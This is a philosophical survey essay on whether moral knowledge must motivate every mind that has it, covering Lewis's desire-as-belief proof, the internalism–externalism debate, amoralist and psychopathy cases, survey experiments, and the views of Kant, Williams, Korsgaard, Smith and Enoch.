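Lewis took the second step because he thought that a fully specified possibility includes the truth about what is good, so we can value it without consulting our own opinions. He said it would be good if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer horribly forever, although he gave this case almost no credence. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this requires possibilities that include claims about their own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing there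 is a further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

Stefánsson and Bradley also argue that the second step conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using, which sets the value of any proposition that is certain to be true at a neutral point. As we become surer of A, its value moves towards that point. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, the news that you will is hardly exciting. An objectivist may dislike making the goodness of A depend on how likely it is, but Stefánsson and Bradley reply that only the numbers change and the ranking of worlds can stay the same.

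Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also rejects the proof, claiming that one of its assumptions is false given Lewis's own commitments. But Russell and Hawthorne (2016), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, argue that results like Lewis's need weaker assumptions than people had thought, and that some of the standard replies therefore fail. One principle they discuss is that, on the supposition that A is better than B, we ought to want A more than B. This principle doesn't require desires to match credences exactly, so giving up the exact match may not be enough to protect anti-Humeanism from such results.

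### From some minds to all

Even if Lewis's proof succeeds, it refutes only a precise claim about how strongly rational people want things. It does not refute the claim that anyone *certain* that moving the pile is good feels at least some pull towards moving it. If Nora's credence in G is already 1, it stays at 1 when she learns A, and no contradiction follows. If the proof fails, that does not show that anti-Humeans are right. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that a Humean can accept the desire-as-belief thesis as a demand of rationality, because she can say that rational people have particular desires alongside their beliefs without saying that the beliefs are the desires or produce them.

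Some philosophers still defend the view that desires are beliefs. According to McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, Alex Gregory holds that desires are beliefs about normative reasons, and argues that this explains their sensitivity to evidence better than the rival view that a desire is something like a perception of value. McCormack defends the rival view. If Gregory is right, Karl may want to move the pile as soon as he believes he has a reason to. But Karl could accept that lighting the pile is wrong and still deny that this gives *him* a reason not to.

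Nagel and McDowell may well be right that Nora's beliefs can move her without a separate desire. A universalist must also claim that no possible mind could have the same knowledge but lack whatever makes it motivate her. Neither Nagel nor McDowell has shown that.

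## People who judge an act wrong and are not moved

Judgment internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must feel some pull towards doing it. One possible exception would refute them, so externalists have described many apparent exceptions. An amoralist is someone who makes sincere moral judgments and is not moved by them at all. Karl is an amoralist if he has really judged that lighting the brush pile is wrong.

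People usually expect moral judgments to motivate, which favours internalism. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, imagines persuading a friend on election day, just before the polls close, that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, says he is glad to have settled the question, and goes home to bed. Most of us would be baffled, and might suspect that he hadn't really agreed. But as Faraci and McPherson point out, reactions like this are evidence of what people tacitly believe about moral judgments, and those beliefs may be wrong. An externalist can say that we expect motivation because nearly everyone we meet cares about what morality protects.

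### The politician, the depressed mother and the libertine

In 1979 Michael Stocker described a politician who had cared in his youth about suffering all over the world and worked to relieve it. Now he cares only about his family and close friends. He knows he could still do a lot for other people, but he no longer wants to.

James Dreier thought it made perfect sense for Stocker's politician to say that his moral views hadn't changed but he had lost interest in doing what was good. But in a passage quoted in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, Dreier added that it is hard to imagine him refusing to make even the slightest effort. A politician who would help if it required no sacrifice still has some motivation. Stocker himself suggested that the man might believe he has already done enough, in which case he may no longer think that he *ought* to do more.

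Depression seems to provide a more familiar example. Bromwich describes a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but can't bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Internalists usually reply that she does have some motivation, but it is too faint to notice.

That reply works only if internalism allows the motivation to be very weak. Zangwill (2008), in *The indifference argument*, argues that anyone who thinks motivation is built into moral belief should also say how much is built in. The natural answer is that the surer someone is that she ought to do something, the more strongly she wants to do it. Other desires may outweigh this one, but two people who are equally sure should have equally strong moral desires. If the mother is as sure as she was before her illness, her moral desire should be as strong as it was then, so even a faint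 desire makes her a counterexample. Internalists can give up the link between confidence and strength, but they then have to explain why the motivation fades when the judgment does not.

Faraci and McPherson raise a different problem. A vase is still fragile when packing keeps it from breaking. Perhaps depression acts like the packing, so that the mother is still disposed to act on her judgment but isn't actually motivated. If so, unconditional judgment internalism would be false even if moral judgments were desire-like states.

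Richard Joyce's example is Eugenie, a character of the Marquis de Sade's. She has been well brought up and has a keen moral sense until some libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Bromwich reports that many philosophers find it hard to believe in someone who wants evil for its own sake. Unlike Karl's, Eugenie's moral judgments affect what she wants, so her case is compatible with the claim that moral knowledge always affects motivation in some way. But universalists claim that moral knowledge motivates people *towards* the good, so they have to say either that she is still weakly drawn to charity or that she has lost knowledge she once had.

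All three examples are about moral judgments, and someone can think that an act is morally wrong without concluding that she ought not to do it. Karl might say that lighting the pile is morally wrong, that morality is no concern of his, and that, all things considered, he ought to light it. He would then be an amoralist, but his view of what he ought to do might still move him. Faraci and McPherson think it is much harder to describe someone who is unmoved by her own conclusions about what to do. Their best suggestion is a woman who believes that doing what she ought would go against everything she cares about. She might find the prospect awful and have no wish to do it.

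### Denying that the judgment is genuine

In reply to such cases, R. M. Hare argued that people sometimes use moral words to report other people's views, which he called an "inverted commas" use. Someone who writes that "justice" in her town involves many public beatings is not calling the beatings just. If Karl means only that most people would call lighting the pile wrong, he hasn't judged it wrong himself, and his indifference is not a counterexample to internalism.

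Some people surely do call acts wrong only to report what others think. But Karl may insist that he is giving his own opinion. He may also disagree with his neighbours about other moral questions and give his reasons. An internalist who still maintains that he is only reporting what others think needs evidence besides his lack of motivation.

Bromwich instead asks what it is to understand a moral judgment. Externalists usually point out that the amoralist applies moral words to the same acts as everyone else, but she argues that this is not enough for understanding. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under a person's weight, and that our memories of sitting on them are mostly delusions. Albert can identify sofas without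 fully understanding what a sofa is.

The example shows that someone can sort things correctly without understanding them. It is less clear that this is true of Karl, because Albert says very odd things about sofas, whereas Karl may say only sensible things about right and wrong. Bromwich accepts this difference and uses the example only to show that externalists can't take the amoralist's understanding for granted. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't identify anything that Karl fails to understand.

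### Restricting the claim

Many internalists have accepted some of the cases and weakened their thesis. One weaker version, conditional internalism, applies only to people who meet a condition such as being rational or psychologically normal.

Michael Smith's version of internalism covers only rational people. It deals well with depression. A severely depressed person often fails to do even what she thinks would make her feel better, so her motives don't fit her own view of her situation. Faraci and McPherson think this mismatch is a good candidate for a failure of rationality. Smith doesn't make the same allowance for amoralists, who in his view try to make moral judgments and fail.

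Mark van Roojen has argued that even a rational person could be an amoralist. Someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H2O, although water is H2O. Similarly, even if being right is being required by reason, a person might believe that an act is right without realising that reason requires it. Smith can answer that competent users of moral words implicitly recognise the connection. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, replies that people can have a concept without grasping it fully. A child can believe that a ball is spherical before she can draw most of the conclusions that follow, and a person with an equally incomplete grasp of "right" may have real moral beliefs and not be irrational if they do not motivate her.

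Restricting the thesis to rational people also weakens it considerably. Zangwill points out that if some moral judgments motivate and others don't, actual motivation can't be essential to moral judgment.

Restricting internalism to normal people exempts more cases. Faraci and McPherson compare a depressed woman with someone who grows up without any moral concepts, joins a society that has them, and learns to use "ought" fluently but never feels motivated to act on it. The newcomer seems only to be repeating what others say, whereas the depressed woman seems to still make moral judgments because she used to be moved by them. But "normal" is hard to define without making the thesis trivial.

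Communal internalists apply the motivation requirement to communities rather than individuals. Faraci and McPherson imagine a planet whose inhabitants speak something very like English and often say that they "ought" to save the dying and care for their children, but are never moved by saying so. Some philosophers conclude that the inhabitants' word doesn't mean "ought". On the strongest communal version, people who use a word that means "ought" must normally be moved by the judgments they express with it. On a weaker version, a community without this motivation can still have the concept, so long as it once had the motivation.

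The story is hard to evaluate because it is unclear why the inhabitants would have such a word. People keep track of what is kind or fair because they care about it. Communal internalism also awkwardly implies that two people could have exactly similar brains and dispositions, yet only one would be making moral judgments, because only one lived among people whom such judgments moved.

Each restriction lets internalists accept more people who make moral judgments without being moved. Karl might be irrational, or abnormal, or one indifferent man in a village of people like Nora. A communal internalist can accept that he judges the fire wrong and feels nothing. So even if communal internalism is true, it doesn't support the claim that moral knowledge moves everyone who has it.

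### Smith's argument from reliable change

Smith's best-known argument against externalism is about people whose moral judgments reliably do move them. He describes a friend from graduate school who believed that it was always right to maximise happiness and minimise suffering. Over the years, arguments persuaded the friend that it is sometimes right to do extra for family and friends even when a utilitarian could not justify it. His motivation changed with his opinion. Smith thinks externalists cannot explain this properly:

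1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is fundamentally right, her motivation reliably changes too.
2. Internalists can explain this, because they think a moral judgment motivates any rational person who makes it.
3. Externalists need a separate desire that keeps motivation in line with judgment whatever the judgment is, and the only suitable one is a desire to do what is right as such.
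4. Someone moved by that desire helps her family only as a means of doing what is right.
5. A good person cares about her family directly.
6. So externalists give a false picture of good people.

A person can want to do whatever is right, *under that description*, or want to do a particular act that is in fact right, such as pulling a child out of a pond. Smith says that people who care about others only because they want to do what is right make a fetish of morality.

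Critics often conflate two complaints about the externalist's explanation of the friend's change of heart: that it is artificial, and that it makes good people look bad. Kauppinen separates them, and a successful reply has to answer both.

Hallvard Lillehammer defended the desire to do what is right as such with cases in which a person's affections favor doing wrong. A father who discovers that his son is a murderer may go to the police only because he thinks it is right, and few people would call his motive a fetish.

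Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, adds an argument that this desire can be rational. In Lerner's example, Delilah owns a factory farm and knows everything about how it affects animals, the environment and the economy, but she has never settled whether running it is wrong. She decides to think it through. She can't be looking for more facts about the farm, because she has them all. The best explanation is that she wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and that doesn't seem irrational. But even if Lillehammer and Lerner are right about their cases, this desire may not explain what Smith's friend did.

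David Copp and Dreier propose that a good person may have a second-order desire to *come to care*, for its own sake, about whatever is right. On their account, when Smith's friend changed his mind, this desire led him to care directly about his family. He would not be helping them merely as a means, so the charge of fetishism does not obviously apply. Kauppinen objects that this explanation is still artificial, because nobody would describe the friend this way without a theory to defend.

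Sigrún Svavarsdóttir observes that people differ widely in how strongly and how steadily their moral judgments move them. Faraci and McPherson use this to suggest that no single desire accounts for all moral motivation. Most good people are kind, respect others, want to be able to justify what they do, and love particular people. Together these motives would usually keep their behaviour in line with their judgments, and would also explain the exceptions. Faraci and McPherson say that vegan philosophers often meet people who are convinced that they ought to be vegan but have no motivation to become so. We tend to believe these people, because we know how hard it is to feel for distant animals or to see anything wrong in drinking milk.

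This is a natural picture of ordinary people, but Smith's friend changed his *fundamental* view, and kindness or love might not have moved him to act on whatever new view he reached. People usually give up utilitarianism because of their intuitions about particular cases, and Kauppinen thinks such moral intuitions are emotional experiences that move us directly. On this account, the friend's new intuitions would have changed both his belief and his motivation, without either having to cause the other.

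An intuition can also move someone against her moral beliefs. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Someone without any intuitions might change his moral beliefs because he trusts a friend's judgment. Kauppinen thinks that such a person really would need a desire to do what is right as such in order to be motivated by his new beliefs. He therefore accepts internalism about moral intuitions but not about moral beliefs. If this is correct, Karl might share Nora's belief but lack her intuition.

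Smith's argument shows how little some externalists had said about good people. It helps universalists much less, because its first premise covers only people whom moral judgments reliably move, and Karl is not one of them. Smith needs a further argument to show that moral judgments reliably move every rational person, and even that argument would leave out minds that are not rational.

### Brain damage, psychopathy and depression

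If real amoralists exist, there is no need to argue about whether imaginary ones are coherent. In *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, Milevski (2016) says a real amoralist would have to be competent with moral concepts, make the moral judgment sincerely, and have no motivation at all to act on it. Milevski defends unconditional internalism and thinks nobody has found such a person.

The last requirement is especially hard to satisfy. People often fail to act on their motives, so inaction is weak evidence that someone has none. Psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, forcefully or persistently someone acts, which makes it hard to measure in someone who doesn't act. They can also ask people about their motives, but people don't always know them and may not admit to socially undesirable ones.

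People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, are one group of possible examples. Saver and Damasio (1991) studied a man known as EVR, whose life had fallen apart after surgeons removed a tumour from this area. He performed normally on tests of social and moral reasoning. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like him still make moral judgments but are completely unmotivated by them.

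Michael Cholbi questioned whether these patients have the moral beliefs that Roskies attributes to them, since what they say conflicts so badly with what they do. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected that the tests used hypothetical situations involving other people. People often reason more maturely about such cases than about their own, and judgment internalism is about what someone thinks she *herself* ought to do. Researchers also tend to describe the patients as having trouble with decisions in general, not only moral ones.

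The point about decisions in general is of limited help to internalists, because if brain damage removed all of a person's motives, it would remove the moral ones too, and unconditional internalism would be false. A better defence is that someone who keeps making terrible decisions may still have some motivation to make better ones.

Psychopaths have attracted even more attention. Most of us distinguish between moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Blair (1995) asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders about examples of both kinds. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction properly, which suggests they didn't understand what makes something morally wrong. Oddly, they tended to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and Blair suspected this was because they wanted to seem reformed.

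Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make it harder to answer just for show. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told the two kinds of wrong apart. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues found only small links between psychopathy and differences in moral judgment. These findings make it hard to dismiss psychopaths in general as incompetent with moral concepts. Jalava and Griffiths have criticised philosophers on both sides for drawing confident conclusions from a few favourable studies of psychopathy.

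Milevski cites other evidence of poor understanding. In one study, psychopaths gave similar emotional ratings to descriptions of a man running from a monster and a man surfing a large wave, although most people would find only one of them pleasant. But Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopaths, like healthy people and other offenders, judged impersonal harm more permissible than direct, personal harm. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

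Milevski answers that judging "knowingly but uncaringly" is close to judging insincerely, because the psychopath only professes standards he doesn't accept. But internalists and externalists disagree about whether someone can accept a moral standard without caring about it. If not caring counts as proof of insincerity, no psychopath could be a counterexample to internalism, however well he understood morality.

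Milevski is more persuasive about depression. Depressed people generally understand moral words and mean what they say, and some studies suggest they see certain situations more accurately than other people do. But there is no clear evidence that they lose their moral motivation. As Cholbi points out, a depressed woman may still be motivated to help but fail to act because she believes nothing she does will work.

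None of these groups has yet provided a clear counterexample. But this is not much evidence that no counterexamples exist, because it is hard to show that someone has no motivation at all.

### What people say about an unmoved judge

Philosophers' opinions about amoralists may reflect the theories they already hold, so several researchers have asked other people. Shaun Nichols (2002) told 26 students about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85 per cent said yes. When Björnsson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, only 48 per cent said yes. Among 40 American college students, the figure was 50 per cent.

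John's story also leaves open whether he has some weak motivation not to hurt people, so Björnsson and colleagues wrote a new one. Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, 20 dollars will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong" but doesn't have the slightest impulse to take it. Different groups read different explanations of her indifference, and each person answered one question about whether Anna understands, believes or "herself thinks" that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. In a further version, Anna does feel an impulse to take the left phone but gives in to a preference for another colour.

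| What people read about Anna | Understands (% yes) | Believes (% yes) | Herself thinks (% yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lacks empathy and is strikingly egoistic | 76 | 46 | 49 |
| She only follows what others call wrong | 51 | 45 | 20 |
| No explanation | 55 | 36 | – |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81 | 70 | – |
| She feels a pull but gives in to her preference | 85 | 80 | – |

The groups ranged from 33 to 88 people. Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist conception of moral belief. They also note that about as many people said Anna "believes" the act is wrong when she merely followed others' usage as when she lacked empathy. So some who said the egoistic Anna believed it may have meant only that she knew what others would call wrong.

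The case of the listless Anna suggests a weaker kind of internalism, though. She has no impulse at all to help, but 70 per cent of people still said she believed her choice was wrong. If most people thought moral belief always came with motivation, far fewer should have said so. The results fit better with the idea that people assume moral judgments *normally* motivate, but accept an exception if they hear a good enough reason for it.

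*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* offers another explanation of why people disagree. It distinguishes "thin" belief, which is just taking something to be true, from "thick" belief, which also involves something like emotional endorsement or a readiness to act. In four experiments, people read about someone who had lost all motivation to do something. Some said whether he *believes* he ought to do it, and others whether "at least on some level" he *thinks* he ought to.

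| Story | "Believes" (% yes) | "At least on some level, thinks" (% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| A politician who no longer helps the poor | 60 | 78 |
| The same, but helping would cost him almost nothing | 46 | 69 |
| A sandwich-shop worker who lies about his overtime | 17 | 76 |
| The same, but he knows of no moral reason to lie | 16 | 55 |
| A copy editor who no longer corrects comma splices | 65 | 87 |

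The paper concludes that internalists are right about thick belief and externalists about thin belief, so the debate is largely verbal. To check that people weren't just agreeing with anything introduced by "at least on some level", the experimenters also asked about a politician who had never supported the poor. Only 6 per cent said he thought he ought to help them.

It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the word "thinks". In Björnsson's study, people gave nearly the same answers about the egoistic Anna whether the question used "herself thinks" or "believes". Perhaps "herself" made people look for real conviction, or perhaps "at least on some level" caused most of the difference in the other experiments. The copy editor case is a more serious problem for internalists. If people also hesitate to say that she believes she ought to correct commas, their hesitation about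 the liar may have less to do with morality than with how they use the word "believe".

Strandberg and Björklund (2013) asked people whether it *could* be that someone thinks she is morally required to give to the starving even if she isn't motivated at all. In most of their scenarios, a majority said yes, as externalists would expect. Björnsson and colleagues point out that "could" is ambiguous. People may use it to mean that something is possible in principle, or only that they can't rule it out from what they have heard.

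Universalists claim that *knowledge* moves people, so the answers about understanding matter most to them. In the main study, 76 per cent said that the egoistic Anna understood that her choice was wrong. In a smaller Swedish sample 62 per cent said so, as did 50 per cent of American students. In each sample, at least half the people were willing to say that someone understood a moral truth and was entirely unmoved by it.

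Specialists are divided too. In an earlier PhilPapers survey, 45 of 102 specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism. The share for internalism, about 44 per cent, is close to the 41 per cent in the 2020 survey. Such surveys can't settle whether Karl is possible, but they make it hard for an internalist to claim that anyone who understands the words "moral judgment" will see that he is impossible.

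### From human beings to every mind

One human being who clearly knew that an act was wrong and felt no pull against it would refute the claim that this knowledge moves everyone who has it. Finding that everyone alive who judged an act wrong felt some pull against it would not establish the claim, because the pull might come from a concern for others that human beings share and that their moral judgments engage. A mind without that concern might still learn what Nora knows and light the pile anyway.

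Jesse Prinz tries to go further and infer from the evidence what moral judgments are. He points out that moral thinking goes with heightened emotion, that provoking emotions can change people's moral judgments, and that people with unusual emotions tend to make unusual moral judgments. He takes this as evidence that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. If he is right, no mind without such attitudes, human or not, makes moral judgments. But Karl may still know every fact about the hedgehogs that Nora knows.

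## Whether every rational agent must be moved

Kantians can accept that Karl is possible and still say that something is wrong with him. In their view, moral knowledge moves every rational agent, so if Karl knows that lighting the brush pile is wrong and feels nothing, he is to that extent irrational. This is conditional internalism, with rationality as the condition. It no longer claims that moral facts move every possible mind, but it still applies to minds very unlike ours. How much it claims about them depends on what "rational" means.

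### Kant's argument

In the preface to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings and not only for human ones. He thought that a rule based on human feelings might be useful to creatures with those feelings but could never be a moral law. His argument, much simplified, is:

1. A rational being who is deciding what to do must think of herself as free.
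2. A free will must follow some law, because a will that followed none would act at random.
3. The law can't come from her desires or from anyone else, because then she would not be free.
4. So only the bare idea of a law is left, and she must act only on policies that she could will everyone to follow.
5. This is the moral law, so every rational being who decides what to do is committed to it.

Philosophers have long doubted whether the principle in the fourth step rules out enough. Karl could apparently will that everyone burn brush without checking it for hedgehogs. Kant objected to cruelty to animals mainly because it blunts the sympathy people need in dealing with one another. Korsgaard disagrees and thinks we have duties to the animals themselves.

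Being committed to a law is also different from being moved by it. Korsgaard's *Kant's Analysis of Obligation* suggests that internalists connect the two by holding that the reason why an act is right is also a reason for doing it, so someone who grasps why the act is right has a motive to do it. Kant thought that a perfectly rational being would follow the law without experiencing it as a command. Human beings have desires that conflict with the law, so they experience it as something they *ought* to do.

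In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagined a prince who threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thought he would admit that he *could*, because he knows that he ought to. By then Kant was treating our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no further proof. Many readers think he had abandoned the earlier argument, though Korsgaard thinks the best account of his view combines elements of both. The example plausibly describes most people, but it is weak evidence about rational beings in general, since Karl might consider the prince's threat and find himself unable to care about the honest person.

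### Owen Wingrave

In 1979 Bernard Williams used a story by Henry James to argue that a person's reasons depend on motives he already has. Owen Wingrave comes from a long line of soldiers and his family insists that he join the army, but he hates everything about military life. His family may say that he has a reason to join regardless of what he wants.

Williams thought this could not be true. If something is a reason for Owen, it must be possible for him to act on it, and for the reason to explain why he did. Suppose Owen thinks clearly, has no false beliefs, and cares about nothing that leads him towards the army. Then it is hard to see how he could come to join *because of* family honour. Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits, as well as desires, among the things a person cares about. He also allowed deliberation to correct mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic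 has no reason to drink the petrol in his glass, even if he thinks it is gin.

On Williams's view, we could still criticize Karl if he had no reason to move the brush pile. In a later paper, he said that we can call a man who mistreats his wife selfish or brutal even if nothing in the man's motives gives him a reason to treat her better. We can likewise call Karl callous, but we can't accuse him of failing to respond to a reason he has.

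In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) agreed that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Rage, grief or depression can stop someone from responding to a reason. Suppose a man with toothache wants to be rid of it, knows that only a dentist can help, and feels no inclination to book an appointment. We would call him irrational rather than conclude that he has no reason to see a dentist. So even the principle that we should take the means to our ends can apply to people it fails to move, and a moral principle might likewise apply to Karl despite his indifference.

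Korsgaard used this to separate two doubts about whether reason alone can guide action. The first is about whether there are any principles of pure reason about what to do, and the second is about whether such principles could move anybody. She argued that the second doubt has no force independent of the first. If there are such principles, a rational person is someone who can respond to them, and Hume's observations about what usually moves people can't show otherwise. If there are none, the question of whether they could motivate us doesn't arise.

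Her argument leaves open whether there are any. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, points out that when a consideration fails to move someone, either it is not a reason for him or he is not considering it rationally. Williams assumed the former, and Velleman agrees with Korsgaard that Williams needed an argument for this. But Owen's family could use Korsgaard's reply too, by saying that family honour is a reason to enlist and that Owen is irrational not to be moved by it. If we think they are wrong about Owen but that Nora would be right about Karl, we need an account of rationality that distinguishes the two cases.

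Williams similarly complained that a philosopher who builds morality into the idea of a rational deliberator "cannot get that conclusion for nothing". According to Velleman, Korsgaard agreed and held that her conception of practical reason would need an "ultimate justification".

### Smith's convergence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tries to give such an account. On his analysis, roughly, an act is right in certain circumstances if all fully rational agents would want people to do it in those circumstances. His definition of full rationality does not mention caring about morality. It requires agents to have every relevant true belief and no false ones, and to deliberate well, which includes revising their desires until they fit together into a unified whole.

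The analysis explains why moral judgment would motivate a rational person. Nora may believe that she would want to move the pile if she were fully rational, yet have no desire to move it. Her desires then don't match her own belief about what they should be, and a rational person corrects that kind of mismatch.

The rational version of a person gives advice rather than just setting an example. Smith borrowed a case from Gary Watson about a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would calmly walk over and shake hands. But the actual player might lash out if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

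Williams could accept most of this and still say that Nora's rational self would want her to move the pile while Karl's would want him to light it. Smith denied that the answer could differ between them. He thought claims about reasons were claims about what *everyone* would want under ideal conditions, and he admitted that there would be no moral facts if rational people's desires did not converge. On his analysis, then, if even one fully rational mind would be indifferent to the hedgehogs, lighting the pile is not wrong, even for Nora.

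Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral argument often produces agreement. People who once disagreed about slavery, for example, have largely come to agree. He thought disagreement often persists because some of those involved defer to a religious authority instead of thinking freely. This is some evidence that people who reflect well will come to agree. But the people who argued about slavery had similar brains, and most of them could already feel sympathy, so we can learn very little from their agreement about a mind that starts without sympathy.

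Coherence alone doesn't seem to guarantee convergence either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about ethics without objective moral truths, gives an example based on three claims:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

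Many people find all three claims plausible, but they can't all be true. Someone who holds all three can become consistent by giving away the price of the suit, by deciding that distance matters, or by deciding that she may let the nearby child drown. Consistency alone doesn't determine which claim she should give up. Nora and Karl could both become consistent and disagree more than they did at the start. Carlsmith worries that if there is no independent truth for reflection to aim at, it could lead anywhere, even to "maximize bricks!"

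Smith could answer that full information and the demand for unity narrow the possibilities. They probably do, but he needs every starting point to lead to the same place. In papers from the 2010s he tried to show that it would. On his account, an ideal agent is very good at forming true beliefs and at satisfying her desires. These abilities can conflict, for instance if she badly wants to believe something whatever the evidence. To be reliably good at both, she must want not to interfere with her own thinking, now or later, and want to preserve her abilities. Smith thought it would be arbitrary to want this only for herself, so she must also want to help other agents and not interfere with them.

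Karl would object to the last step. His plans depend much more on his own ability to think clearly next year than on a stranger's, so it does not seem arbitrary for him to protect his own and ignore the stranger's. It is also unclear how far a concern for other agents' ability to reason would extend to hedgehogs.

### The aim of acting

Constitutivists hope to find something that every agent must care about simply because she is an agent. Velleman introduces the idea through chess. A reason to sacrifice a pawn applies to anyone playing the game, whether she is bold or cautious. A player may want to lose because her opponent is a sensitive eight-year-old, but to lose she has to stay in the game, and so must keep pursuing its aim, however half-heartedly. If she moves the pieces aimlessly, she has stopped playing, and reasons for sacrificing a pawn no longer apply to her.

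Velleman thinks belief works the same way. We can accept a claim for the sake of argument, or imagine for fun that it is true. We *believe* it only if we, or our mental faculties, accept it with the aim of getting the truth right. Evidence is therefore a reason for anyone who has beliefs on a subject. Someone with no such aim isn't believing at all, so he can't be believing badly.

To find a similar aim in action, Velleman compares two ways of catching a glass. A child accidentally knocks one off a table, and your hand shoots out before you know what is happening. Later an older child picks up a glass, smirks and calls, "Here, catch!" In both cases you are trying to save the glass, but only in the second is the catch fully your action. Velleman explains the difference like this:

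1. You have a standing inclination to be in conscious control of what you do.
2. The inclination restrains you from acting on your other motives until you have accepted that you are going to.
3. Once you accept that you will catch the glass, the same inclination reinforces your desire to save it, because by catching it you do what you had in mind.
4. Your movement becomes a full action by showing this inclination, much as a state of mind becomes a belief by showing an inclination towards the truth.

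Velleman calls this aim autonomy, and thinks that considerations count as reasons for acting because they bear on it. He admits his remarks are only a sketch, but if he is right, all agents share at least one motive, and we can describe it without mentioning morality.

But Karl already has this aim. He knows that he is about to light the pile, and he lights it because he has accepted that he will. This would not surprise Velleman, who rejects the ancient view that all action aims at something good, partly because he thinks people can pursue ends they regard as bad. An aim that every wrongdoer shares is a secure basis for a theory of action, but it gives Karl no motive to spare the hedgehogs.

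Korsgaard tries to get morality itself out of agency. The argument of her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. To answer, they need a principle, and they find one in some description under which they value themselves, such as mother, friend or citizen.
3. A person could give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reasons to do anything. She needs them because she is a reflective creature, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.
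4. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are not private. If her humanity gives her reasons, other people's humanity gives her reasons too.
6. So she must value humanity in everyone.

Karl thinks seeing the flames is worth something. Korsgaard would say that it is worth something only because he has chosen it, so he must also value his power to choose. In a passage quoted in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, she calls the power of rational choice "the condition of all value". But Karl could agree that he would value nothing if he could not choose, and still not value the power of choice for its own sake, just as he would value nothing without oxygen but need not value oxygen for its own sake.

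The fifth step is even harder to defend. Korsgaard argues that just as we can't hear a language we know as mere noise, we can't keep other people's reasons out of our thinking. If someone calls your name, you have to either stop or decide to ignore her. This shows that Karl will understand a plea as a plea, but not that he will treat it as a reason to do anything.

G. A. Cohen raised a different problem in a reply to the lectures. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who cares nothing for ordinary morality but lives by a code of strength and honour. On Korsgaard's account, his identity seems to oblige him to kill when the code demands it. Korsgaard accepted that in a sense he has this obligation, but thought that if he kept reflecting, he would find that he had to give up the role. Her answer works only if valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing everyone's.

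In later work Korsgaard connects morality to agency even more closely. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes her as saying that we make ourselves agents by choosing in accordance with the principles of practical reason, "especially moral principles". This suggests that someone who acts badly isn't really acting, which makes it hard to see how we could blame him. Korsgaard answers that bad actions are still actions, though defective ones, just as a house that lets in the rain is still a house. But then Karl can be an agent, even if a defective one, and he may be extremely effective at achieving his aims.

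### Shmagents

In 2006 David Enoch argued that constitutivism would fail even if something like Korsgaard's argument succeeded. If nobody can count as an agent without valuing humanity, Karl might reply that he doesn't mind what we call him. In a passage quoted in Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Enoch has such a character declare, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", meaning something very like an agent but without the aim that agents must have. The rules of chess bind only people with a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise bind only those with a reason to be agents, and that constitutivists can't get this further reason from the nature of agency.

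Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Every other activity is also an exercise of agency, including deciding whether to take up chess or give it up. And when we ask whether we have good reason to be agents, we are already doing what agents do, looking for reasons and responding to them. A person can end her agency by killing herself, but she is still an agent while she considers it. So a shmagent who demands a reason is already taking part in the activity he claims to stand outside. If a creature truly indifferent to reasons made the same sounds, Ferrero thinks they would matter no more than the sounds of a parrot reciting them.

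Enoch also suggests that someone might take part in agency only half-heartedly, without adopting its aims. Ferrero answers that a person who goes through the motions of acting is still acting, even though a person who goes through the motions of chess at gunpoint is not really playing chess.

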